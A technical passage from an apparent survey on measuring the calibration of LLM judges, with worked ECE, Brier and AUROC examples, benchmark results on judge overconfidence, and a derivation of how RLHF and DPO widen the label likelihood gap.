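The ceiling also limits how much a judge's agreement with people can show. *AltRA-Test* (2026) is a statistical test of whether a model can replace one annotator on a panel without lowering the panel's agreement. Judges passed it in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. But for preferences between generated videos, the agreement score among the humans was only 0.04, so there was little agreement to preserve and passing would show very little.

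### ECE, Brier score and AUROC

For the rest of this section, take an invented judge whose 100 verdicts an evaluator has marked right or wrong by some agreed standard.

| Confidence | Gap in nats | Verdicts | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 60 | 45 | 0.75 |
| 0.65 | 0.62 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 |

To compute ECE, the evaluator sorts the verdicts into bins of similar confidence, takes the distance between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and weights it by the bin's share of all $n$ verdicts:

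$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr| = 0.6 \times 0.20 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.14$$

Here $B_k$ is the set of verdicts in bin $k$. The judge's confidence differs from its accuracy by 14 points on average, and nearly all of that difference comes from verdicts with wide gaps.

The Brier score is the average squared distance between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $o_i$, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

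$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c_i - o_i)^2$$

A right verdict at 0.95 adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025. At 0.65 the amounts are 0.1225 and 0.4225. The total is 23.35, so the score is about 0.23, where lower is better. A judge that assigned 0.5 to every verdict would get 0.25. This judge would have scored better, at 0.21, if it had reported its overall accuracy of 0.69 as its confidence in every verdict.

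AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with half credit for ties:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(c_{\text{right}} > c_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}} = c_{\text{wrong}})$$

Pairing each of the 69 right verdicts with each of the 31 wrong ones gives 2,139 pairs. The right verdict has the higher confidence in 45 × 16 = 720 pairs, and the two tie in 45 × 15 + 24 × 16 = 1,059. Counting each tie as half gives (720 + 529.5) / 2,139, or about 0.58, not much better than the 0.5 of a coin toss.

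Suppose the evaluator now replaces 0.95 with 0.75 and 0.65 with 0.60, so that each confidence equals the accuracy in its group.

| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original confidences | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Reset to 0.75 and 0.60 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.58 |

AUROC stays the same because the order of the verdicts doesn't change. The Brier score falls by 0.025, which is the weighted squared distance between the old confidences and the accuracies, 0.6 × 0.20² + 0.4 × 0.05². The new score is 0.2085, compared with 0.2139 for giving every verdict a confidence of 0.69. So once the confidences match the accuracies, separating the judge's more accurate verdicts from its less accurate ones improves the score by only 0.005.

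The Brier score depends on the standard as much as ECE does. Li and colleagues show that if the outcome is one random person's vote, the expected score on a pair is

$$(p - p^*)^2 + p^*(1-p^*)$$

where $p$ is the judge's preference probability. The second term is there whatever the judge does. On a pair that people split 60 to 40, a judge that reports exactly 0.60 scores 0.24, one that reports 0.50 scores 0.25, and one that reports 0.95 scores 0.36. The last judge picks the more popular answer and still does worse than a judge that won't take a side. The formula also means that a Brier score of 0.23 would be poor on easy arithmetic and impossibly good, on average, for pairs with a 60 to 40 split.

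Accuracy would rank these judges differently, since it depends only on which answer each judge picks. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proves more generally that the best possible judge predicts the majority vote if the score is accuracy, and the average of the annotations if the score is based on squared error.

If an evaluator has enough votes to estimate the human vote share on each pair, the most direct check is to measure how far the judge's probability is from that share. Baan and colleagues use total variation distance, which for two options is $|p - p^*|$, or 0.35 for the judge at 0.95. When they rescaled all of RoBERTa's outputs by one constant, its ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.03, which on its own would suggest the problem was nearly solved, but its average distance from the human vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

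### Error against the share of verdicts accepted

For triage, a curve is more practical. The evaluator accepts the verdicts in order from most to least confident and plots the error rate among those accepted so far against the share accepted.

In the example, the first 60 verdicts all have the same confidence, so accepting any number of them at random gives an expected error rate of 25%. The curve then rises slowly to 31% when the evaluator accepts every verdict. If confidence carried no information, the curve would be flat at 31%. If confidence ranked every right verdict above every wrong one, the error rate would stay at zero until the evaluator had accepted 69% of the verdicts, and then climb to 31%. The average error rate over the curve is 26% for this judge, 31% for the uninformative ranking and 5% for the perfect one.

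The curve also shows something that AUROC doesn't. An operator who can live with 10% errors has no usable cutoff here, even though the judge claims 95% confidence on 60 of its verdicts. Resetting the confidences leaves the curve where it was, since it too depends only on order, but it would at least warn the operator. (Acceptance rules that guarantee a maximum error rate start from the same trade-off.)

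### Easy pairs and disputed pairs

Suppose the evaluator adds 100 easy pairs, such as a sensible reply against gibberish, and the judge gets 99 of them right with a confidence of 0.99 on each.

| Verdicts | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 100 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.58 |
| Easy 100 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| All 200 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

The judge now looks well calibrated and good at spotting its own errors, although nothing about its original verdicts has changed. ECE halves because half of the verdicts now have almost nothing wrong with them. The jump in AUROC is stranger, since 0.81 is far above the figure for either half. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the formula that explains it:

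$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the fraction of right–wrong combinations in which both verdicts come from the same group, which is 0.42 in the example. Within groups, AUROC is still 0.58. Between groups it is 0.98, because most of those combinations compare a right verdict on an easy pair with a wrong one on a harder pair. The higher figure adds only that the judge can tell gibberish from a hard choice.

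This happens with real data too. Bulut found that a measure of problem difficulty predicted success with an AUROC of 0.873 on 192,000 solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, even though it was computed without looking at the attempt being predicted. A reconstruction of a published method for predicting success from a model's first few tokens reached 0.849 overall but 0.496, about chance, among attempts at the same problem. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, tested five reasoning models with four measures of token-level certainty, one of them an average gap between the likeliest token and the twentieth likeliest. Every measure was better at identifying the questions a model tends to get right than at separating right from wrong responses to the same question.

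Pooled AUROC is a fair measure for triage, which is mostly a matter of telling hard pairs from easy ones, as long as the test has the same mix of pairs as the real work. It is a poor guide when the confidence has to separate competing answers to one question, or when the real work consists of close calls. Pooling can also reverse which of two methods looks better, which is partly why *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) does not use pooled AUROC as a headline result.

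Plain agreement rates have the same weakness. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a judge agreed with the reference labels on 67.6% of comparisons between similar replies, excluding ties. Adding comparisons with deliberately bad replies raised the agreement rate to 88.2%.

Mixing easy and hard questions can hide miscalibration. People tend to be overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones, which *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the hard–easy effect. If a judge assigns 0.80 confidence to every answer on equal numbers of hard and easy questions, and is right on 65% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones, its ECE is zero. Narrower bins wouldn't reveal the problem because the confidence is the same for both, so the evaluator has to split the results by difficulty.

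Items should also be split by how much the human labelers agree. Elangovan and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet's majority label with the human majority label on MNLI, another dataset about whether one sentence implies a second. Each item had five human labels.

| Human agreement on the item | Share of items | Humans with each other | Model with human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 58% | 1.00 | 0.89 |
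| At least 80%, not unanimous | 25% | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Below 80% | 16% | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The model appears to do as well as a person on the disputed items, but it falls 11 points short on the unanimous ones, where mistakes are hardest to excuse. Elangovan and colleagues explain why the first result is misleading by imagining a labeller that answers at random. If two people have already disagreed about an item, a third label can't make their agreement any worse. An overall average combines both kinds of item, so it depends on the proportion of disputed items in the dataset, which can be large. In the conversations that *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) collected, all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of items.

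That paper treats disagreement as a measure of difficulty, which is reasonable when people disagree because the question is hard. But a judge may find it easy to predict that people will split evenly over two jokes, and hard to spot a proof error that every mathematician would recognise. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, separates disagreement among people from the judge's ignorance of where they stand, and doesn't count a correct forecast of a split as an error. Either could produce a likelihood gap near zero. More expert labels reduce only the ignorance, so an operator who escalates every narrow gap may spend much of the budget confirming that people disagree.

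### Bins and sample size

Measured ECE is rarely zero, even for a perfectly calibrated judge. Suppose such a judge's confidences are all very close to 0.80, and the evaluator sorts 100 verdicts into ten bins of ten. Just by chance, some bins will have seven correct verdicts and others nine. These deviations don't cancel, because ECE uses absolute distances, so the expected ECE is about 0.10. With 10,000 verdicts in the same ten bins, it is about 0.01. An ECE of 0.10 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of verdicts.

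Fewer bins reduce this noise but can conceal real errors. If verdicts at 0.80 are right 90% of the time, and equally many verdicts at 0.90 are right 80% of the time, a single bin containing both shows no error. The best number of bins balances these two problems, and *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that it grows with the sample. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) derives an optimal number from bounds on the bias. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias of a squared version of the measure becomes negligible if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of verdicts.

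ECE also depends on where the bins lie. Li and colleagues use ten bins of equal width between 0 and 1. The five bins below 0.5 stay empty, and a judge whose confidence is nearly always very high will have most of its verdicts in the top bin. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* avoids this by using ten bins with equal numbers of verdicts. The two methods can give different values for the same verdicts, so a reported ECE should come with its binning method.

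Splitting results by difficulty or agreement leaves fewer comparisons in each group, which makes the estimates noisier. Elangovan and colleagues also looked at MT-Bench. For one pair of chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 57% of the unanimous comparisons and 76% of the contested ones, the reverse of what one would expect. But there were only 14 unanimous comparisons, so the 57% figure has a standard error of about 13 points.

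The invented judge's 100 verdicts are also a small sample, enough to show that it is overconfident but not that its wider gaps are more reliable. At a confidence of 0.95, its accuracy of 75% has a standard error of 5.6 points, so the 20-point shortfall is very unlikely to be chance. The 5-point shortfall at 0.65 could easily be. Accuracy differs between the two groups by 15 points, with a standard error of 9.5, so the judge's confidence could still be unrelated to whether its verdicts are right. With 400 verdicts in the same proportions, the standard error of that difference would fall to 4.8 points, and the evidence that wider gaps are more reliable would be fairly strong.

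## What tests of model judges have found

When researchers check judges' verdicts against a standard of correctness, verdicts with wide label gaps are usually right more often than those with narrow ones, but much less often than the preference probability implies. How overconfident the judges are depends mostly on which pairs of answers they judge. Several average about 0.95 confidence or more whether they get 85% of a set of pairs right or 60%.

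### Open judges and human preferences

Badshah and colleagues tested the label gap most directly. They gave four open models 2,000 answer pairs from each of three preference datasets, MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, the last of which collects votes from the public. They left out ties, put the two answers in random order and asked for a verdict without reasoning. They read the logits of "A" and "B" once per pair and counted a verdict as correct if it matched the human choice.

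AUROC ranged from 0.66 (Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench) to 0.80 (Qwen2.5-32B on RewardBench), so the gap does carry information. Expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.09 (Llama-3.1-70B on RewardBench) to 0.24 (Qwen2.5-7B on MT-Bench).

The researchers also ran two of the judges on JudgeBench and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of preferences between harmful and safe replies. The table shows Qwen2.5-14B's results on all five datasets. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is the highest average confidence the judge could have had given those two figures. If the judge was overconfident in every bin, the sum equals its average confidence.

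| Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.850 | 0.140 | 0.739 | 0.990 |
| Chatbot Arena | 0.779 | 0.207 | 0.697 | 0.986 |
| MT-Bench | 0.752 | 0.234 | 0.704 | 0.986 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.674 | 0.261 | 0.688 | 0.935 |
| JudgeBench | 0.600 | 0.367 | 0.575 | 0.967 |

Accuracy falls by 25 points from RewardBench to JudgeBench, while the last column hardly changes. The judge's ECE is therefore mostly a record of how many of the pairs it got wrong. (The JudgeBench row needs some caution, because the paper gives its sample as 2,000 pairs per dataset and JudgeBench has only 620.)

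An average confidence of 0.99 corresponds to a gap of about 4.6 nats, and about 95% of this judge's verdicts on MT-Bench had a confidence above 0.9. Most of the information reflected in AUROC must therefore come from differences among wide gaps. The logistic function converts a gap of 3 nats to a confidence of 0.95 and a gap of 7 nats to 0.999, so rounding the probabilities before storing them may remove much of that information.

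A larger judge helps more on some benchmarks than on others. From Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-32B, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 75.7% to 88.1% and ECE fell from 0.210 to 0.107. On Chatbot Arena, accuracy rose by only 3 points and ECE fell from 0.218 to 0.201. Results also varied by benchmark for Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B, a small model trained specifically to judge pairs. Its ECE was 0.06 on RewardBench, lower than that of any of the four general models, but 0.16 on MT-Bench and 0.18 on Chatbot Arena.

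### How a judge can score below 50%

Tian and colleagues tested 14 models on the 350 JudgeBench pairs that GPT-4o wrote, and reported log-probability results for eight of the models. All results are percentages.

| Judge | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 78.3 | 6.8 | 85 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.4 | 34.5 | 98 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.1 | 42.6 | 98 |
| GPT-4o | 50.9 | 45.0 | 96 |
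| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.3 | 50.8 | 99 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.4 | 53.5 | 97 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 28.0 | 66.0 | 94 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 23.4 | 64.6 | 88 |

Every judge except DeepSeek-R1 had a Brier score of about 0.35 or more, which is worse than the 0.25 a judge would get by always reporting 0.5. Four of the judges scored below 50% when choosing between two answers, and two of those scored below 30%. Random guessing on 350 pairs would almost never score below 42%, so it is unlikely to explain the two lowest scores.

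The likely explanation is how *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) scores verdicts. It shows the judge every pair of answers in both orders. A pair counts as correct if the judge picks the right answer both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Two ties or contradictory verdicts count as wrong. A judge that picks an answer at random each time would therefore score 25%, and one that always answers "A" would score 0%. The paper compares its results with a guessing baseline of 50%, but that baseline fits only a judge that guesses once per pair and gives the same answer in both orders.

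Several small judges had different problems in the original JudgeBench tests. Mistral-7B chose answer A in 624 of 700 verdicts and scored 7.4%. PandaLM declared a tie 479 times and scored 13.1%. One version of Prometheus 2 gave 246 verdicts that the researchers couldn't read as a choice, such as "10/10", and scored 39.4%. JudgeLM-7B gave inconsistent verdicts on 60% of pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped, and scored 25.1%.

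Tian and colleagues don't say which rule they used, but their figure for GPT-4o, 50.86%, is exactly what Tan and colleagues got with a plain prompt under the two-order rule. Ties can't explain the low log-probability scores, because the formula compares only "A" and "B" and always favours one of them. The most likely cause is that the verdicts changed when the answers were shown in the other order.

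There is also a rough check. Li and colleagues, whose main subject was the cheap judge JEV, ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on the same 350 pairs and scored a single order. The two models got 71.7% and 64.0%, which is 8 or 9 points more than in the table above. If $c$ is the share of pairs that a judge gets right in both orders and $f$ is the share on which its verdict flips, then

$$\text{two-order score} = c, \qquad \text{average single-order accuracy} = c + \frac{f}{2}$$

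Flips on about 17% of pairs would explain a difference of 8 or 9 points. That rate is plausible, since the most consistent judges in the original JudgeBench tests, two Skywork critics, were inconsistent on 18% to 19% of pairs. The prompts also differed, so flips may not explain the whole difference.

Other benchmarks are more lenient when a judge's verdict flips with the order of the answers. *JudgeSense* (2026) also shows every pair in both orders, but scores each verdict separately, so a judge that always answers "A" gets 50%. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) treats a flip as a tie and gives each answer half a point. A judge that is right in both orders on 45% of pairs, wrong in both on 25%, and flips on the other 30% would score 45% by JudgeBench's rule and 60% by either of the others.

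The counting rule matters even more for ECE. A label gap from one reading reflects confidence in one verdict, but the two-order rule counts a pair as correct only if the verdicts in both orders are right. A judge that reports 0.75 every time and is right on 75% of verdicts, independently in each order, is perfectly calibrated on single verdicts. But it gets both orders right on only 56% of pairs, so scoring its confidence against the two-order rule would give an ECE of 0.19.

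If this is what happened in Tian and colleagues' test, their ECE figures overstate how overconfident the judges were about individual verdicts. GPT-4.1's average confidence was at most 98%, so with a single-order accuracy of about 72%, it would be overconfident by about 26 points instead of 34. The correction could be much larger for GPT-4.1 nano. If its single-order accuracy was at least 50%, its confidence was too high by at most 44 points on average, not 66. These errors would still be very large. The small Qwen models were overconfident by about as much when Badshah and colleagues scored them on JudgeBench in one order.

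### Why the results differ

AUROC depends heavily on the choice of questions, even among questions with objective answers. *Auditing the Judge* had three open models solve mathematics problems and judge their own solutions, then compared the probabilities of "YES" and "NO" as the verdict. Qwen2.5-7B had an AUROC of 0.87 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. On JudgeBench, the same model's AUROC was 0.56. A mix of easy and hard problems, as in GSM8K, raises AUROC. JudgeBench has much less of that mix, because it includes only questions that GPT-4o got right in some samples and wrong in others. The tasks also differ, since the model judges a single solution on GSM8K and a pair on JudgeBench.

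The strength of the judge also matters. On the same mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.85 for Gemma 3 12B. To see where a stronger judge makes a difference, Li and colleagues sorted items by how many of 13 other models got them wrong. When all 13 were right, JEV and GPT-6 were both right more than 99% of the time. When six to nine were wrong, GPT-6's accuracy was 15 points higher than JEV's. When at least ten were wrong, both judges were right only 9.6% of the time, although many of those labels were questionable. A benchmark of mostly easy items would therefore make two very different judges look equally reliable.

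Reasoning before the verdict can lower or raise a judge's expected calibration error (ECE). It can make the judge much more accurate on problems that have to be worked out. With the same judging prompt, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 70.6% on JudgeBench at low reasoning effort and 80.9% at high effort, while GPT-4o scored 56.6%. But reasoning also tends to push the label probabilities towards 0 or 1, which worsens calibration unless accuracy is close to 100%.

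DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model with log-probability results in Tian and colleagues' test, doesn't fit that second tendency. Its average confidence was at most 85%, the lowest of the eight models. Its ECE was 38 points lower than GPT-4o's. Higher accuracy accounts for 27 of those points and lower confidence for the rest, but the paper gives no clear reason for the lower confidence. A result from one model is weak evidence that reasoning makes a label gap trustworthy.

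Whether a judge's confidence looks justified can also depend on how correctness is defined. On Chatbot Arena, the correct answer is the one that a single person voted for. Because people disagree, a judge's accuracy is limited, which may be why it rose only from 75% to 80% between the 7B and 70B judges.

Benchmark labels are sometimes wrong. In the HaluEval benchmark, a judge uses given evidence to check whether an answer contains a fabrication. Li and colleagues had a team member, who could not see the labels or verdicts, check the judges' apparent errors in a sample of 240 answers. Most turned out to be errors in the benchmark. After corrections, only 4 of GPT-6's 32 errors and 10 of JEV's 30 remained, and the calibration scores changed accordingly. JudgeBench's labels were much more reliable. Of the 69 items on which the two judges disagreed, the human checker agreed with GPT-6 on 57 and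 with JEV on one.

### What produces confident errors

A model judge is easy to work with if it makes mistakes only when its likelihood gap is narrow. Mistakes with a wide gap are more dangerous, and some of their causes are known.

Swapping the order of two answers doesn't change their quality, so if a judge's verdict changes, it is wrong in at least one order. For Qwen2.5-7B on JudgeBench, averaging the label probabilities over both orders cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.34 to 0.17, while accuracy stayed at about 59%. About half of the miscalibration in its single-order judgments therefore depended on answer order. Stronger judges are less sensitive to order. GPT-6's accuracy on JudgeBench changed by less than a point depending on whether the better answer came first or second, while JEV's changed by 6.4 points. JEV reversed its verdict on 95 of 1,850 pairs, but its confidence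 was 0.9 or more on only 3 of those 95, so order mainly affects its verdicts on close calls.

A carelessly designed test can hide position bias completely. An early version of *JudgeSense* always put the correct answer first, and most judges got a perfect score that reflected only the order of the answers.

On JudgeBench, JEV showed no sign of the preference for longer answers that people often suspect in model judges. When the answers differed in length, it picked the longer one 46% of the time, and the longer one was better 50% of the time. Among pairs of similar length, it was right on 75.1%, slightly less than its overall 78.6%, so length doesn't explain its errors on this benchmark. This result covers one judge on one benchmark, and others may well behave differently.

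**Style.** Elaborate wrong answers misled JEV much more than long ones did. RM-Bench presents right and wrong answers in several styles, from plain to detailed. JEV was right on 85.4% of pairs when both answers had the same style, but on 76.6% when the wrong answer was more elaborate. GPT-6's accuracy fell only from 91.8% to 90.1%. JEV's confidence also became less informative, with its AUROC falling from 0.84 to 0.76. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, the error rate was 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate and 7.9% when the worse answer was. A wide likelihood gap from JEV may therefore partly reflect good presentation.

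Something similar may happen with answers that look relevant but don't do what the user asked. LLMBar tests whether judges can spot such answers. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) took verdict-token probabilities from five judges on LLMBar's 419 items and tested whether the judges' average confidence could identify the items that the majority got wrong. The majority was wrong on 37% of the test items, and the AUROC was 0.50, which is no better than chance. On four other benchmarks, the AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.72. The LLMBar estimate comes from small test sets, but it is a reason for caution about using confidence on pairs designed to mislead.

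A model that gets a problem wrong will probably find the wrong answer convincing when someone else gives it. Tan and colleagues had four models solve the JudgeBench questions and judge pairs of answers to them. For three of them, accuracy at judging was within about 2 points of accuracy at solving. The researchers also built a second set of pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's judging accuracy fell from 64.3% on the original pairs, which GPT-4o wrote, to 44.8% on the new ones, while GPT-4o's fell by less than 3 points. A preference for its own style can't explain Claude's drop, because Claude wrote both answers in each new pair. More likely, the new pairs contained the kinds of errors that Claude tends to miss.

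**Missing information.** A judge may also be confident when it has no way to check an answer, as JEV was when it looked for fabrications without a reference text. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4, which wrote their probabilities as text, did little better on the same responses. They agreed with 54% and 56% of the human labels, and their average confidence was 0.94 and 0.96.

Different judges can make the same confident errors. JEV was wrong on about 50 of the 2,332 benchmark items where its confidence was 1. On all but 2 of the 2,332, GPT-6 was right when JEV was right and wrong when JEV was wrong. Bad labels probably explain some of these apparent errors, but where the labels are good, asking GPT-6 for a second opinion would have caught almost none of the errors.

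### Newer judges and access to log-probabilities

The direct tests of the label gap mostly cover open models and older closed ones. Li and colleagues' comparison includes GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it had these models write down a probability for each label, which doesn't measure the likelihood gap. The results still show how much judges have improved. GPT-6 and GPT-5.6 each got 93.1% of the JudgeBench pairs right with each pair shown in a single order, and GPT-6's stated confidence separated its right verdicts from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.91.

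A more accurate judge can still make many of its errors with high confidence. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro was more accurate than JEV, but 68% of its errors had a stated confidence of 0.9 or more, compared with 12% of JEV's and 25% of GPT-6's.

Recent open models have this problem too. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, Qwen3.5-27B remained overconfident, with an ECE of 0.10, even after the researchers fitted its scores to human votes. The other seven judges had an ECE below 0.06 after the same fitting. Qi and colleagues found a worse problem in three Qwen3.5 judges, which were more confident when they were wrong and so had an AUROC below 0.5.

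Repeating these tests on a particular judge requires access to its log-probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model such as Qwen, Llama or Gemma can read every logit. OpenAI and Google explain in their developer guides how to get log-probabilities, but some of their models may not provide them. Tian and colleagues reported log-probability results for GPT-4o and three GPT-4.1 models, but for o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 they used only written confidence and repeated sampling. An operator would therefore need to check whether a particular model provides log-probabilities, and check again after an upgrade.

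Another option is to use a specialised judge, such as JEV, that returns label probabilities as part of its normal output. Li and colleagues report that the best open-weight models of this kind now match JEV's accuracy.

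## How post-training changes the gap

Nearly all the judges tested so far are post-trained models, and post-training probably causes much of their overconfidence. A base model is trained only to predict text, and it scores best when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. Reinforcement learning scores a model on the answers it gives, so the model does best by putting nearly all its probability on the answer that scores highest. This can widen the likelihood gap by several nats, even if the model learns nothing new about which answer is better.

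### Why predicting text rewards calibration

A base model learns by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative log-probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model meets many questions that it can't tell apart, and the answer is A for 60% of them and B for the rest. If it gives A a probability of $p$ every time, its average loss is

$$L(p) = -0.6\ln p - 0.4\ln(1-p)$$

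The loss is lowest at $p = 0.6$, where it is 0.673. It rises to 0.696 at $p = 0.7$ and to 1.229 at $p = 0.95$, because at $p = 0.95$ the loss is 3 nats on each question whose answer is B. The gap that minimizes the loss is therefore 0.41 nats, which is also the calibrated gap.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) extends this argument from single tokens to whole answers. It groups answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one, and defines a model's confidence as the total probability of the most likely group. If a model is right on only 60% of the questions where this confidence is 70%, making every answer in the top group slightly less likely on those questions would lower its loss. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment can lower its loss.

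They assume, without proving it, that training a base model finds any improvement that is easy to learn. They argue that these adjustments are easy to learn only if the model can predict which answer it will give before it writes the first token. To test this argument, they trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict each model's own answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

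The main experiment tested base and post-trained versions of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, sampling 50 answers to each trivia or mathematics question. Base models that answered directly were nearly all well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident in mathematics. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 samples gave a different one. The theory allows for this, because a model that has to work through a problem can't predict its answer beforehand. Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence.

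### What a reward does to the gap

Now suppose the model earns a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the same questions, answering A with probability $p$ earns an average of

$$0.6p + 0.4(1-p) = 0.4 + 0.2p$$

Suppose A is right 60% of the time, B is right the rest of the time, and the model earns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Its expected reward rises with $p$, its probability of answering A, until $p = 1$. A model that answers A 60% of the time earns 0.52 on average, and one that always answers A earns 0.60. Someone who has to answer should give the likelier answer every time, so the reward encourages the right choice, but the model's probability for A no longer matches how often A is right.

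The same thing happens with preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 51% of people prefer one reply to another and the reward model reflects this split exactly. A model that only maximises the reward will produce the majority's choice every time.

In practice, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the instruction-tuned model that training started from. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average difference between the two models' log-probabilities over the answers that the new model writes. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the trained model $\pi$ should maximise

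$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The probabilities have to add up to 1, so at the optimum the derivative with respect to each of them must equal the same constant $\lambda$:

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \beta = \lambda$$

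Rearranging gives

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - C(x)$$

where $C(x)$ depends on the question but not on the answer. It therefore cancels when one answer's log-probability is subtracted from another's:

$$g_{\text{new}} = g_{\text{ref}} + \frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{\beta}$$

The new gap is the reference model's gap plus the reward difference divided by the penalty strength, β. If the reference gap is 0.4 nats and the first answer's reward is higher by 0.3, the new gap is 0.4 + 0.3/β nats.

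| Model | Gap in nats | Preference probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.1 | 3.4 | 0.97 |
| Trained with a penalty of 0.05 | 6.4 | 0.998 |

The probability of 0.97 is higher than either input justifies. The reference model gives the first answer a probability of 0.60, and if the reward model was trained in the usual way, a reward difference of 0.3 means about 57% of people would prefer that answer. Halving the penalty raises the probability to 0.998 without any new evidence.

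DPO has the same optimum, so it widens the gap in the same way. The DPO margin reverses this by subtracting the reference model's gap from the trained model's and multiplying the result by the penalty. Here that is 0.1 × (3.4 − 0.4) = 0.3, which gives 57% again. Someone who has both models and knows the penalty can therefore recover what the reward implied about people's preferences, but the trained model's gap isn't enough by itself.

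A developer may well want this sharpening. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good assistant should be aware of it, but shouldn't assert it in half of its replies on the subject. However, the sharpened likelihood gap can mislead someone who reads it as a forecast of which answer is right or what people prefer.

Real training runs usually stop before they reach the optimum, which limits how wide the gap gets. Xiao, Li and colleagues point out that early stopping can't remove the bias entirely, because training still moves the model toward the wrong optimum.

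### Damage to scale and damage to order

The formula also shows when the damage is easy to repair. For example, the reference model might have gaps of 0.5 and 2 nats on two pairs of answers, with a penalty of 0.1.

| | First pair | Second pair |
|---|---|---|
| Reference gap | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| New gap if the reward differences are 0.15 and 0.60 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| New gap if the reward differences are 0.40 and 0.10 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

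With rewards of 0.15 and 0.60, both gaps become four times as wide. Temperature scaling, which divides every gap by one fitted constant, can undo this because dividing by 4 restores the original values. With rewards of 0.40 and 0.10, the first pair's gap becomes the wider one. Temperature scaling can't restore the original order, because dividing both gaps by the same positive constant doesn't change which is larger.

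AUROC depends only on the order of the gaps, so comparing it before and after training shows whether that order has worsened, while ECE mixes damage to the order with damage to the scale. Training can also improve the order. If the reward differences track correctness more closely than the reference gaps did, the trained model will better separate right answers from wrong ones, even though its gaps are far too large.

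### From written answers to a judge's labels

The formula applies to the answers that training rewards, which in RLHF are mostly full replies to users. A judge's "A" and "B" follow a judging prompt, and training may never have rewarded either label. The training still changes the weights that produce those labels, so it reaches the label gap indirectly, but the algebra can't predict by how much. (If a developer does reward correct verdicts during training, the label is the answer and the formula applies to it directly.)

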